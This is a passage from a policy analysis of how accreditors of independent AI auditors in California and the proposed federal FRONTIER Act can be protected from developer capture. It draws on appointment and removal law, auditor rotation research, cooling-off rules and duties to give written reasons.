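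The enacted text on GovBuddy leaves the decisions to the Government Operations Agency. The state Senate confirms the agency's secretary, and the governor can remove the secretary at will. Developers lost their two reserved seats, but their engineers kept a place in the working groups. The governor gained control over the whole decision, and the Legislature's role shrank to confirming the secretary and receiving reports.

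Senate confirmation may come too late to affect the first criteria. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January 2027, and the criteria are due by 1 May. A California appointee can usually serve for up to a year while awaiting a Senate vote, so a new secretary could publish the criteria before senators question her about them. Senators could still ask for the drafts at an early hearing, while their pending votes gave them some leverage.

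California's choice is not obviously worse than the July commission. Voters would know whom to blame for a bad IVO, whereas seven part-time commissioners could have blamed one another. An agency can also hire technical staff more easily than a small commission. But if a future governor wants to help a particular developer, nobody inside the agency can outvote the secretary. A modest fix would be to require the secretary to consult a small panel, partly chosen by the Legislature, before designating or removing an IVO.

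### The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill concentrates power even more, in the Under Secretary who would license IVOs. One line in its definitions section creates the post and lets the Secretary of Commerce fill it, without requiring Senate confirmation. The president nominates the department's existing under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, so the new one would face less scrutiny than they do.

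The Constitution lets Congress give the head of a department the power to appoint "inferior officers", meaning officials who work under somebody the Senate has confirmed. The drafters can argue that the Under Secretary qualifies because the Secretary of Commerce would supervise the post. But the Secretary could probably also dismiss the Under Secretary, since whoever appoints a federal official can usually remove her unless a law says otherwise, and the bill offers no such protection. A developer unhappy about a strict IVO would need to persuade only the Secretary, who also has to think about American companies' sales and competition with China.

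An earlier draft of the bill gave the licensing job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing part of the Commerce Department. The Secretary would have appointed the center's director too, so the change did not take an appointment away from the Senate. The earlier draft also authorized $100 million a year for three years and let the center pay technical experts more than ordinary government salaries. The introduced bill does neither. An Under Secretary without good staff would have to rely on developers for technical advice, even if she was independent when she arrived.

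Senate confirmation would bring a public hearing, where senators could ask about the nominee's shares, former employers and plans for licensing. It could also delay the duty to use an IVO, which would take effect only after the first licence. Senators who opposed verification could hold up the requirement by holding up the nominee. Congress could avoid this by setting a fixed date for verification to begin and naming a career official to issue licences while the post was vacant.

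### Who can remove the PCAOB's members

The PCAOB shows how much the power of removal can matter. The SEC appoints its five members to staggered five-year terms after consulting the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. The 2002 law originally allowed the SEC to remove a member only for serious misconduct or an unjustified failure to enforce the rules.

An accounting firm and a group called the Free Enterprise Fund challenged this arrangement. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause, which meant that PCAOB members had two layers of protection from removal by him. The Court held, five to four, that this left the president with too little control. It struck down the PCAOB members' own protection but allowed the board to continue, and the SEC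 has since been able to remove them at will.

The SEC has repeatedly used its control over the board. In December 2017, after the leak of inspection plans to KPMG, it replaced the entire board and made William Duhnke chair. In June 2021, under a new SEC chair chosen by President Biden, it removed Duhnke and invited candidates for all five seats. Two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Elad Roisman, objected that the process was hasty and that the precedent might discourage good people from serving.

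The pattern continued after President Trump returned to office. Erica Williams, who had become chair after Duhnke's removal, left in July 2025 at the request of the new SEC chair, Paul Atkins. House Republicans had tried to abolish the PCAOB and move its work into the SEC, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the proposal could not go into that year's budget bill. Early in 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a former Ernst & Young partner, as chair, along with three other new members.

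So the staggered terms offered little protection. In practice the SEC could replace a majority of the board at once, even though the terms were set to open only one seat each year, which would limit how far a new SEC could move the board's median.

These events are weak evidence of capture by accounting firms. Williams's board had imposed record fines on auditors, which gave firms a reason to welcome her departure, but a new administration may replace a regulator just because it disagrees with her. At-will removal is also useful if inspectors are leaking their plans to a firm and somebody needs to change the board's leadership quickly. A law could separate these cases by letting the appointer suspend a member immediately for suspected misconduct but requiring evidence before a permanent removal. For a federal accreditor, though, whether such a rule is constitutional is part of a larger dispute.

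### *Trump v. Slaughter* and a federal accreditor

In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He did not accuse her of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds for removal in the FTC's statute. The Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Slaughter sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* the Court agreed to decide whether Congress may restrict the president's power this way. In September 2025 it let him keep her out of office while the case continued.

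That interim order is enough reason not to rely on removal protection alone to keep a federal accreditor independent, whatever the final judgment. A removed member who sues may spend much of her term waiting for a ruling while her former colleagues approve auditors without her. The threat of removal could also make the remaining members more cautious long before a court rules.

If the president can dismiss members at will, a partisan-balance requirement is also much weaker. The FTC's statute says that no more than three of its five commissioners may belong to one party, but it does not require the president to fill the remaining seats. After Trump dismissed Slaughter and the other Democratic commissioner, only Republicans were left, and the commission still complied with the rule. A better rule for an AI accreditor would suspend its power to approve or remove auditors if too many seats were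 vacant. But a president who wanted no audits could then leave seats empty, so a career official would need limited power to renew existing approvals.

Making the accreditor a private nonprofit would not necessarily keep the president from having a say in who runs it. The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit, but both sides in *Free Enterprise Fund* accepted that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

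The federal removal cases concern the president's powers and don't bind California, so the state could restore the protections in SB 813's January draft if its own constitution allows them. Members of a state accreditor could then be harder for politicians to dismiss than their federal counterparts.

### Split appointments in college accreditation

The United States already has a committee that reviews college accreditors, the National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity, which advises the Education Department on which ones the government should recognize. A college needs approval from a recognized accreditor before its students can receive federal grants and loans, so the committee's advice affects a great deal of money.

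Until Congress changed the law in 2008, the Secretary of Education appointed every member. Now there are eighteen members with six-year terms, chosen as follows:

- six by the Secretary of Education;
- six by the Speaker of the House, with three recommended by each party's leader there;
- six by the Senate's president pro tempore, with three recommended by each party's leader there.

This gives the legislature a much larger share than Encode won in California. It also guarantees places for the minority party, which the July draft of SB 813 did not. But the president's party still has an advantage, because it gets the Secretary's six choices and three from each chamber, whether or not it controls Congress. If it held the White House long enough to fill every seat, it could choose twelve of the eighteen members. Long terms slow this down, because appointees from the previous administration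 stay on.

Congressional leaders could not appoint the members of a federal body that itself licensed AI auditors. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that they may not appoint people who exercise executive power, such as enforcing the law. They can appoint members of the college committee because it only advises. That federal rule does not bind California, so legislators there could appoint people who vote on an auditor's approval.

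The committee can only advise, and in the case of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools, the Secretary's power to decide mattered more than the careful division of seats. That accreditor had approved campuses run by Corinthian and ITT, two large for-profit college companies that later collapsed. In 2016 the committee recommended ending the accreditor's recognition, and the Obama administration did so. A judge later ordered the department to reconsider because it had ignored relevant evidence, and Betsy DeVos, the next Education Secretary, restored the recognition in 2018. The committee again recommended ending it in 2021, and the department made that decision final in 2022.

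Even so, an advisory committee with split appointments would improve the FRONTIER Act. The bill already provides for expert panels to advise the Under Secretary, and Congress could choose some of their members, with seats for both parties and limits on ties to developers. An Under Secretary could still license a weak IVO, but she would have to reject the advice of people she had not appointed who had examined the application.

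## Do limited terms, rotation and cooling-off periods help?

A developer that has won over an official or an auditor benefits for as long as that person stays in the job. Lawmakers often respond by limiting that time, but a "term limit" in auditing can mean four different things, each of which prevents a different way of capturing officials or auditors.

| What the law limits | Route to capture it closes | Risk it creates |
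|---|---|---|
| How long an accreditor's member serves | Winning over one member and relying on her for decades | She may try to please whoever can reappoint or hire her |
| How long an accreditation lasts | Keeping a lenient auditor approved because nobody acts against it | The accreditor can threaten a strict auditor with refusal |
| How long an auditor works for one developer | Rewarding leniency with another year's work | A new auditor knows less about the developer |
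| How soon people can move between auditor and developer | Hinting at a job in return for leniency | Experts may avoid auditing altogether |

One kind of limit cannot replace another. For example, a board whose members all leave after five years could still renew a lenient auditor's accreditation every time the auditor applied.

### Terms on an accreditor's board

A member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever can grant it, especially as the current term runs out. Trial judges in Pennsylvania have a similar incentive because they must periodically win a public vote to stay in office. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) studied 22,095 criminal cases there from the 1990s and found that judges gave harsher sentences as the vote approached. They attributed roughly 1,800 to 2,700 years of prison time to this effect. The pressure on a member seeking reappointment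 could be stronger, because few voters follow a judge's sentencing closely, while a governor can follow an accreditor's decisions in detail or hear about them from developers.

A single, non-renewable term removes that pressure but makes the member's next employer matter more. The best-paid jobs for somebody with her knowledge are at AI developers. Suppose she earns $250,000 a year and would lose the rest of her salary if somebody exposed a deal with a developer. With four years left, she has $1 million at stake, so a 30% chance of exposure gives her an expected loss of $300,000. With three months left, her expected loss is less than $19,000. A hint of a job worth an extra $100,000 to her should not sway her with four years left, but it might with three months left. A pension that she would forfeit for misconduct would keep the stakes high until she left. The law could also make the job less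 valuable to her by delaying when she can take it.

Staggered terms slow a takeover of the board. If five members serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, a governor who wants lenient audits needs until her third year to appoint a majority. With seven members and seven-year terms, she needs until her fourth. But a successor who wants to repair the board has to wait as long. Staggering therefore protects whatever majority the board already has, which makes the first appointments especially important. Staggering also does little if the appointer can dismiss members at will, as the SEC has shown with the PCAOB.

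Short terms waste expertise. If a member needs a year to learn the job, that takes up a third of a three-year term but a seventh of a seven-year term. Inexperienced members also depend more on the permanent staff, whose jobs have no time limit, so developers might try to influence the staff instead. For an AI accreditor, a single term of six or seven years with a restriction on the member's next job looks better than a short renewable term.

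### How long an accreditation should last

SB 813 sets no expiry date for an IVO's designation. Frequent renewals would catch more weak auditors but would also give the accreditor more chances to get rid of strict ones.

We can use the earlier five-member board, with one captured member and three votes needed, to estimate how much each side of this matters. At each renewal, a fit strict auditor has an 82% chance of being renewed and an unfit lenient one has an 18% chance. We assume that both start accredited and that neither can return once refused. The table gives the average time each would stay accredited over ten years.

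| Life of an accreditation | Fit, strict auditor | Unfit, lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 7.0 years | 2.4 years |
| Five years | 9.1 years | 5.9 years |

Shortening the term from five years to two means the lenient auditor loses 3.5 years and the strict one loses 2.1. That may be worthwhile if many approved auditors are lenient, but not if the strict auditor is the only independent specialist in its area. The figures also don't account for the threat of non-renewal, which may lead an auditor to soften its reports as each renewal approaches.

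The ISO system is a reasonable compromise. Accreditations last up to five years, and inspectors check some of the auditor's work at least every two. They can find a bad auditor early without requiring a new vote on every good one. The accreditor could also let an existing approval continue until it decides on renewal, so that officials cannot remove an auditor by leaving its application unread.

### Changing the auditor

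Developers can still reward an approved auditor with repeat work. Rotation rules limit how long the relationship can last by requiring a change of either the individual auditor or the whole firm. In the United States, the lead partner on a public company's audit must step down after five years, but the firm can stay. The EU generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with possible extensions. California limits how long a company can keep the same verifier for its greenhouse-gas reports.

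Italy provides the closest test of whether the hope of reappointment makes auditors lenient. From the mid-1980s, a listed company there appointed an audit firm for three years, could reappoint it twice, and then had to change. The firm could therefore hope for another term during its first six years but not during its last three. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) tested whether auditors became stricter in those last three years. They used 1,184 sets of yearly accounts from 171 companies between 1985 and 2004. For each, they calculated how far working capital exceeded the amount predicted from the company's sales, since a large excess can mean that the company is overstating its profits. The excess was lower in the audit firm's last three years than in its first three, by about 1.2% of sales.

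This fits the idea that auditors are stricter when they cannot be reappointed, but there are other possible explanations. Auditors might have learned more about the company over time. If that were the main cause, one would also expect a difference between the first and second three-year periods, but Cameran and colleagues found no significant difference in a basic comparison. The outgoing firm also knew that a competitor would soon see its work, and may have wanted to leave no mistakes for it to find. In 2006, Italy replaced the three-yearly reappointments with a single nine-year appointment.

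Another study of Italy was much less favourable to rotation. In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that new auditors worked 17% more hours in their first year but charged 16% less. Later fee increases more than recovered the discount. The quality of audited earnings was also lower in the three years after a change than later in the relationship. According to Bocconi University, outgoing auditors charged more in their final year but did not do worse work.

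Although the two studies reach different conclusions, both found that audits were better late in the auditor's relationship with the client. A term limit may make the outgoing auditor stricter, but the client then has to start again with an auditor who doesn't know the company.

Changing only the lead partner loses less knowledge than changing the whole firm. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used unusually direct evidence from China, which showed whether auditors had made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have wanted to fix problems before a colleague found them, while the new one looked at the accounts afresh.

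The benefit of rotating audit partners may depend on how concentrated the audit market is. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 Chinese companies and found better audits in the three years after a partner changed, but no improvement in places where a few large audit firms dominated. The market for frontier AI audits is likely to be similarly concentrated.

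*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, also found little benefit from rotation in the United States. The data covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audits did not get worse the longer a partner stayed with a client, and there was little evidence that new partners brought a fresh look. One reason may be that the new partner works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client. The firms also had successors "shadow" the outgoing partner before taking over. However, all these partners knew they would have to leave, so the study cannot show how they would have behaved without a limit.

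An audit partner who can return to a client has less reason to be strict before leaving. China lets partners return after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that partners were more likely to return to clients whose accounts had needed larger corrections just before the two years ended. Returning partners also tended to treat their old clients more favourably.

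AI audits could easily have the same problem. If only two auditors can assess a developer's biological risks and the law sets a three-year limit, one will audit years one to three, the other years four to six, and the first will return in year seven. Each has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer while it is away. Forbidding their return would leave nobody qualified to do the work. If developers still choose and pay their auditors, they can also use each compulsory change to look for a more lenient one.

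A three-year limit would also mean that a third of all audits were an auditor's first at that developer. A new auditor knows less about the developer's models, but that knowledge soon goes out of date anyway. It matters more that a new auditor doesn't know which records to request or which employees understand them. Changing the lead auditor every few years, while a different organization repeats part of the work, would keep much of this knowledge of records and staff. The auditor would also have reason to expect somebody else to find its mistakes, which may be what made the outgoing Italian firms careful.

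### Auditors who leave for the developer

Many people who evaluate AI could earn more by building it. Credit rating agencies had the same problem, since companies and banks often hired the analysts who rated them. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared departing analysts' ratings with those from other agencies. Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs. The paper found no evidence that they inflated other companies' ratings, so general optimism would not explain the pattern.

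But the chance of a better job can also make people work harder. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts and 24,406 of their ratings of securitized debt between 2000 and 2009. She judged an analyst's accuracy by how much a separate Moody's team later changed the ratings. More accurate analysts were more likely to get jobs at prestigious investment banks whose deals Moody's rated. To test whether the prospect of such a job improved their work, Kempf used changes in the banks' demand for staff and departures by colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other products. A one-standard-deviation rise in an analyst's chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

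Kempf also found that favouring a particular bank's deals with generous ratings made an analyst more likely to get a job there, though generous ratings did not improve an analyst's chances with banks in general. ProMarket notes that the quality of analysts' ratings of their future employers fell during their last year at Moody's. Kempf therefore prefers banning analysts from joining companies they have recently rated, rather than from joining any bank.

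A narrow ban, covering only moves to firms whose work a person has assessed, would probably restrict a larger share of moves in AI than in credit rating. In Kempf's data, 27% of analysts left for one of the banks studied, and 13% went to a bank whose deals they had personally rated, so a narrow ban would have affected about half of the moves. There are far fewer frontier developers than there were banks, and an evaluator may examine several of them in a year. The ban would still let someone who had audited one developer take a job at another they had not audited.

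Broader restrictions risk driving experts away. *Regulations and Brain Drain* links US rules against conflicts of interest to the departure of star stock analysts from investment banks, and interprets this as a loss of expertise for investors. An AI researcher who would be barred from all jobs at developers after a year of auditing might go straight to a developer instead. The accreditor could make a narrow restriction easier to accept by paying part of the person's salary while it lasts.

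Officials may also arrange their careers around a restriction. US federal employees face tighter limits on the jobs they can take after leaving government once their base salary passes a threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao examined payroll data on 23 million federal employees and found that unusually many earned just under the threshold, which suggests that they were protecting their chance of a job in industry. An accreditor should therefore base its restrictions on duties, such as inspecting audits or voting on approvals, rather than on pay.

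### How California weakened its rule

AB 1405 originally banned auditors from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of finishing its audit, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of April 2025. Legislators then also banned auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described both bans as ways to prevent possible collusion. California law generally voids agreements that stop people from practising their profession, so the text in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) expressly exempted the ban on jobs after an audit from that law.

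The enacted version on CalMatters is weaker about jobs after an audit. Auditors may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company while they are taking part in the audit, but they can start negotiating as soon as they finish. The ban would stop them from openly bargaining for a job during the audit, but the hope of getting one later may still be enough to make them lenient.

The restriction on former employees still lasts 12 months, but it now covers fewer people. An auditor may not assign anyone who worked for the audited company during that time and had "material responsibility for, or material participation in" the subject of the audit. A developer's former cybersecurity engineer could therefore help to audit its tests for biological risk immediately after leaving, unless the law's general conflict rule prevented it. The change is sensible in such a small field, though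 an engineer from one team may still be reluctant to criticize friends in another.

The enacted text also fixes an ambiguity by making the new rules refer to individuals. The earlier bans applied to the "AI auditor", which the bill defined as a person, partnership or corporation. A corporation can't take a job, so it was unclear whether the bans covered its staff. A ban on auditing a company that had "employed the auditor" in the past year might also, if read broadly, have stopped an audit firm from working for the same client two years running.

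The Government Operations Agency could repair some of the damage without another law, because AB 1405 lets it adopt further professional standards on independence. Restoring the one-year ban might invite a lawsuit, since legislators had removed it. But the agency could require auditors to report when an employee leaves for a company they recently audited, and then have another auditor repeat part of that employee's last audit. US law has required rating agencies to do something similar since 2010. Repeating the work would make any favour from the departing employee less useful to the developer, while leaving honest auditors free to change jobs. However, the standard might not apply to licensed accountants because of their exemption.

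### Recent employees and their shares

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, but recognize that a long one might exclude too many experts. They suggest that a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a very specific technical task, rather than as lead auditor. For example, somebody who left a developer in March could explain its training logs to an audit team in June, while the lead auditor drew the conclusions from them. The auditor would have to justify this exception and disclose it prominently.

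The lead auditor might then be only a front for the former employee, who would do all the real work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen but point out that it could also happen without conflict rules. They propose that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. The accreditor could also inspect the working papers to see who chose the tests and who drew the conclusions.

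A cooling-off period does not remove the conflict of interest created by owning shares. If an engineer leaves a developer with $3 million of its shares, and a critical audit would reduce their value by 2%, that audit would cost her $60,000. It would cost her the same a year later if she still could not sell them. Under Brundage and colleagues' rule, she could still contribute to an audit of that developer, though not lead it. AEF-1 would exclude her, which is safer but harder to apply when so many experts have worked for the same few companies.

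Shares can also bias her against other developers, because a harsh audit of a competitor might make her shares more valuable. The earlier text of AB 1405 covered only a financial interest in the audited company. The enacted law covers any financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, so it could apply to shares in a competitor. But it does not make clear when one employee's holding counts as the audit firm's interest.

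Almost anyone with a pension might own small holdings in AI developers through index funds. Brundage and colleagues distinguish these from direct holdings and suggest adapting the investment rules that other auditors already follow. They also propose a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Private developers could offer to buy departing employees' shares at the price of the latest funding round. The offer should go to all leavers on the same terms, because a developer that could choose whose shares to buy would have another way to reward a friendly auditor.

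## Do written reasons, publication and appeal help?

Term limits and cooling-off periods reduce what an official can gain by favouring a developer, but they do not show why she made a decision. If an accreditor must explain each approval, refusal, renewal and removal in writing, a judge or journalist can compare the explanation with the published criteria and the evidence.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw defends the duty to give reasons in *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy* (2018). Unelected administrators cannot justify a decision by pointing out that they won a vote, as legislators can, so they have to connect it to the facts and to the law that gives them their power. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), US federal judges have given the duty some force by assessing an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot think of better ones later.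 Under the same rule, an accreditor that refused to accredit a strict auditor to please a developer would have to commit to a pretext before it knew what evidence might come out.

Written reasons also let people compare decisions. Suppose an accreditor refuses one auditor because 40% of its income comes from a single developer, then approves another that gets 45% from the same company. Each decision might look sensible alone, but anyone who read both would want to know why the accreditor treated the two auditors differently.

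Matthew Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of "Hard Look" Judicial Review*, explains how reasons can help even a judge who cannot follow the technical argument. A thorough explanation takes a lot of staff time, so an agency will write one only for decisions it values enough. If a full explanation costs an accreditor $30,000 in staff time, it will write one for an approval it values at $50,000 but not for one it values at $10,000. A judge who receives a full explanation can therefore infer that the accreditor values the approval at $30,000 or more.

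However, this signal shows how much the accreditor wants the decision, not why. An official who expected a job worth $100,000 to her would also get the explanation written. The requirement would stop her only if a false explanation were harder to write than a true one. A false one usually is harder if the accreditor must address the evidence against its decision, because she would then have to explain away the auditor's failed tests as well as praise its staff.

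The work of writing reasons can also distort decisions if only refusals require them. The federal Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to give brief grounds when they deny a written application, but not when they approve one. Under a similar rule, an understaffed accreditor would find it easier to approve a doubtful auditor than to refuse it. A refused applicant also has a reason to challenge the decision, whereas approving a weak auditor harms no one in particular. Approvals therefore need written reasons at least as much as refusals do.

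### What a useful statement would contain

"The applicant lacks sufficient technical expertise" would fit almost any refusal. A useful statement would be specific enough for somebody to prove it wrong. It would include:

- the published criteria that the accreditor applied, and their date;
- the evidence on each one, including the results of any practical test or repeated audit;
- the best evidence against the decision, and why the accreditor did not find it decisive;
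- how the accreditor treated similar applicants, with an explanation of any difference;
- who took part, who withdrew because of a conflict, and which developers commented on the application;
- for an approval, the kinds of audit it covers, and for a refusal, what the applicant would have to change.

For example, an accreditor might refuse to accredit a firm because the firm found only two of six faults planted in a test model, when the published pass mark was four. The firm could then dispute the marking or hire better engineers and reapply. If the accreditor approved the firm anyway, it would have to explain why two was enough, and the next applicant to find only two could demand the same treatment.

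Naming the developers that commented would let readers see whether one had complained about an applicant that was finishing a critical report on it.

### Judicial appointments in England and Wales

Britain's Constitutional Reform Act 2005 combines written reasons with a limited veto. An independent Judicial Appointments Commission runs the competition for a High Court vacancy and sends one name to the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts. The Lord Chancellor can accept the candidate, reject her as unsuitable, or ask the commission to reconsider. He can ask for reconsideration only if there is too little evidence that she is suitable, or evidence that she is not the best candidate on merit. He must give the commission his reasons in writing.

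The minister can use each power only once per vacancy. If he rejects the first candidate, the commission must choose somebody else. He can ask the commission to reconsider its second choice, but if it sends back the same name, he must accept it. If it offers a third person instead, he can choose either the second or the third. He can therefore delay an appointment and remove one candidate, but he cannot keep refusing until the commission picks his favourite.

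Parliament moved much of the detail into regulations in 2013 and narrowed the minister's role. The Lord Chief Justice now makes the equivalent decision for most courts below the High Court, and the Senior President of Tribunals makes it for most tribunals. The Supreme Court has its own selection commission.

Ministers have rarely used these powers. *The Politics of Judicial Independence in the UK's Changing Constitution* (Gee, Hazell and colleagues, 2015) describes about five rejections or requests for reconsideration among more than 3,000 recommendations in the commission's early years. In 2010, Jack Straw asked a selection panel to reconsider its choice of Nicholas Wall, who had criticized government policy, to lead the family courts. The panel chose Wall again and Straw accepted him.

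The low number could mean that ministers seldom disagreed, that having to justify a rejection deterred them, or that selectors avoided candidates they expected a minister to reject. Ministers give their reasons to the selectors, not the public, so outsiders knew about the Wall dispute only through a leak.

In a version for AI auditors, the limit should apply to each applicant instead of to each vacancy, because a judicial vacancy has to be filled, while an accreditor can approve any number of auditors or none. An expert panel would recommend approval or refusal, and the politician in charge could send the recommendation back once, with published reasons based on the criteria. The panel's second answer would be final.

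California could probably do this by statute. Congress would find it harder, because in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) the Supreme Court held that a Senate-confirmed official must be able to review the decisions of patent judges. A federal panel that could overrule the Secretary of Commerce would probably face the same objection. Congress could still require the Secretary to publish reasons for departing from the panel's advice.

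### When accountability improves judgement

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed decades of experiments in which people had to justify their judgements to others. Many found no improvement. People thought more carefully and self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy, judged how people had decided rather than what, and had a legitimate reason to ask.

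People tended to say what the audience wanted to hear when they knew what that was, but if they learned about the audience only after committing themselves, they spent their effort defending the position they had taken. In one experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, participants who had already recorded their opinions on political questions became more rigid when they had to justify them. Those who had not yet recorded their opinions gave more complex answers if they did not know the audience's views.

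Having to justify a decision can also make people worse at ignoring irrelevant information, apparently because they want to use everything they have. A reviewer might give weight to an auditor's elegant office or famous clients because these are easy to mention in a report.

Most of these were short laboratory studies, often with students, so we cannot infer from them how large the effects would be among professionals who decide similar cases for years. They do suggest that an accreditor should tell reviewers from the start that an outside expert will check their method, and then have each reviewer write a provisional assessment before hearing what the head of the agency or any developer thinks. If the agency head decides first and then asks staff for a memo, they will probably write a defence of the decision.

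Publishing everything said in a meeting has different effects from publishing reasons. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates learned that transcripts of their past meetings still existed. Most had believed that staff erased the recordings after writing the minutes. The Federal Reserve then agreed to publish transcripts five years after each meeting. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses software that identifies topics in text to compare meetings before and after the change, focusing on newer members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations.

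After the change, newer members came better prepared, discussing a wider range of economic topics and citing more numbers. But they also took less part in back-and-forth debate and conformed more. The newer members gained influence, measured by how far their topics spread to later speakers, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. The study measured what members talked about, not whether they set better interest rates. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had found that members became less willing to voice disagreement.

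An accreditor could get much of the benefit of preparation by publishing its reasons, including any dissent, while keeping the discussion private. It is harder to decide whether to publish each member's vote. Published votes let the public see if a member always sides with a developer. They also let the developer confirm that a member voted as it wanted before rewarding her, and see which members to oppose when their terms end. An inspector general with access to unpublished votes could look for patterns without revealing the votes to developers.

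### The college accreditor that lost recognition twice

The case of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) shows what can happen when a government makes a well-supported decision without considering all the evidence. ACICS had approved the Corinthian and ITT campuses, and in 2016 it accredited about 245 colleges. That year, the Education Department's staff agreed with the advisory committee that ACICS should lose its recognition.

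| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | A senior Education Department official ends recognition |
| December 2016 | Secretary John King rejects ACICS's appeal |
| March 2018 | A federal judge orders the department to reconsider |
| April 2018 | Secretary Betsy DeVos restores recognition during the new review |
| November 2018 | DeVos continues recognition and gives ACICS a year to fix two failings |
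| June 2021 | A senior official ends recognition again |
| August 2022 | The deputy secretary rejects ACICS's appeal |

The department had asked ACICS for more information in 2016 and received about 36,000 pages, but did not consider them before ending recognition. Judge Reggie Walton ruled that this broke the Administrative Procedure Act. He held that the department had to look at the evidence and decide again, but did not find that ACICS deserved recognition.

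Other evidence suggests that the original decision was right. Department staff reviewing a new application from ACICS found in a draft report that it failed 57 of 93 criteria. The department released the draft in June 2018 after a think tank sued for it. DeVos's officials later concluded that ACICS met 19 of the 21 criteria they were reconsidering. Their published explanation listed several other accreditors as supporters of ACICS, but some of them denied having written in its support, and the department had to issue a correction. Outsiders could catch that mistake only because the department had put its reasons in writing. In 2020, USA Today reported that ACICS had accredited a university in South Dakota with no sign of students or teachers.

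The final decision came in 2022, 68 months after King's, but the duty to consider evidence did not cause all of that delay. The first lawsuit took 15 months, during which ACICS remained unrecognized, and DeVos's review took another eight. ACICS then kept its recognition for 31 months because DeVos had decided it should, and the last appeal took 14 months. Still, Walton's ruling helped DeVos, who would otherwise have had to approve a new application that her own staff had found badly deficient.

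So the requirement protected ACICS's right to a fair hearing, but it also helped delay a removal that was probably justified. The department could have avoided the delay by reading what it had asked for. An AI accreditor should set a deadline for the last submission and limit its length, so that an auditor cannot overwhelm a small staff with documents and then sue because they missed one.

The law can also separate the right to an appeal from the right to keep working during it. UA.News reported that under California's November recommendations, an order to shut down a dangerous model would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would be enough. An auditor's suspension could work the same way. If a judge found the accreditor's reasons inadequate, she could give it 60 days to reconsider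 without restoring the auditor's full approval. Federal judges sometimes leave a flawed decision in force while an agency corrects it.

The first appeal should go to people who did not make the decision, and they should have to rule soon enough that a strict auditor would not lose its clients before winning its appeal.

### What California will publish

SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs. The enacted text on GovBuddy doesn't require the agency to explain why it approved, refused or removed an IVO, or to publish a list of approved organizations, and it provides no appeal. The July draft would have required publication of "standards, procedures, and criteria", but the final law leaves out procedures. Newsom's executive order partly fills that gap by requiring the agency to publish its suspension and removal procedures, according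 to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A later governor could withdraw that order.

AB 1405 gives ordinary registered auditors more protection, because they get notice and a chance to respond before removal. But the text on CalMatters lets the agency decide how an auditor may contest its removal, and does not require anyone outside the agency to hear the challenge. The agency does not have to publish its reasons for removing an auditor, so a developer might see only that the auditor's name is no longer on the list.

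General state law helps with some of this. Under the California Public Records Act, anyone can ask for an IVO's application or a developer's letter opposing it, but a request can only obtain reasons that somebody wrote down. The Legislature exempted several kinds of safety report from that act when it passed SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. SB 813 contains no such exemption, so the agency could withhold records only under general exemptions, such as those for trade secrets.

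State courts are a weaker substitute. In *Topanga Association for a Scenic Community v. County of Los Angeles* (1974), the California Supreme Court required an agency to set out findings that connect its evidence to its decision. That rule mainly applies where the law requires a hearing, and SB 813 does not require one. A refused applicant could still ask a judge to overturn an arbitrary decision, but the judge might have little to examine.

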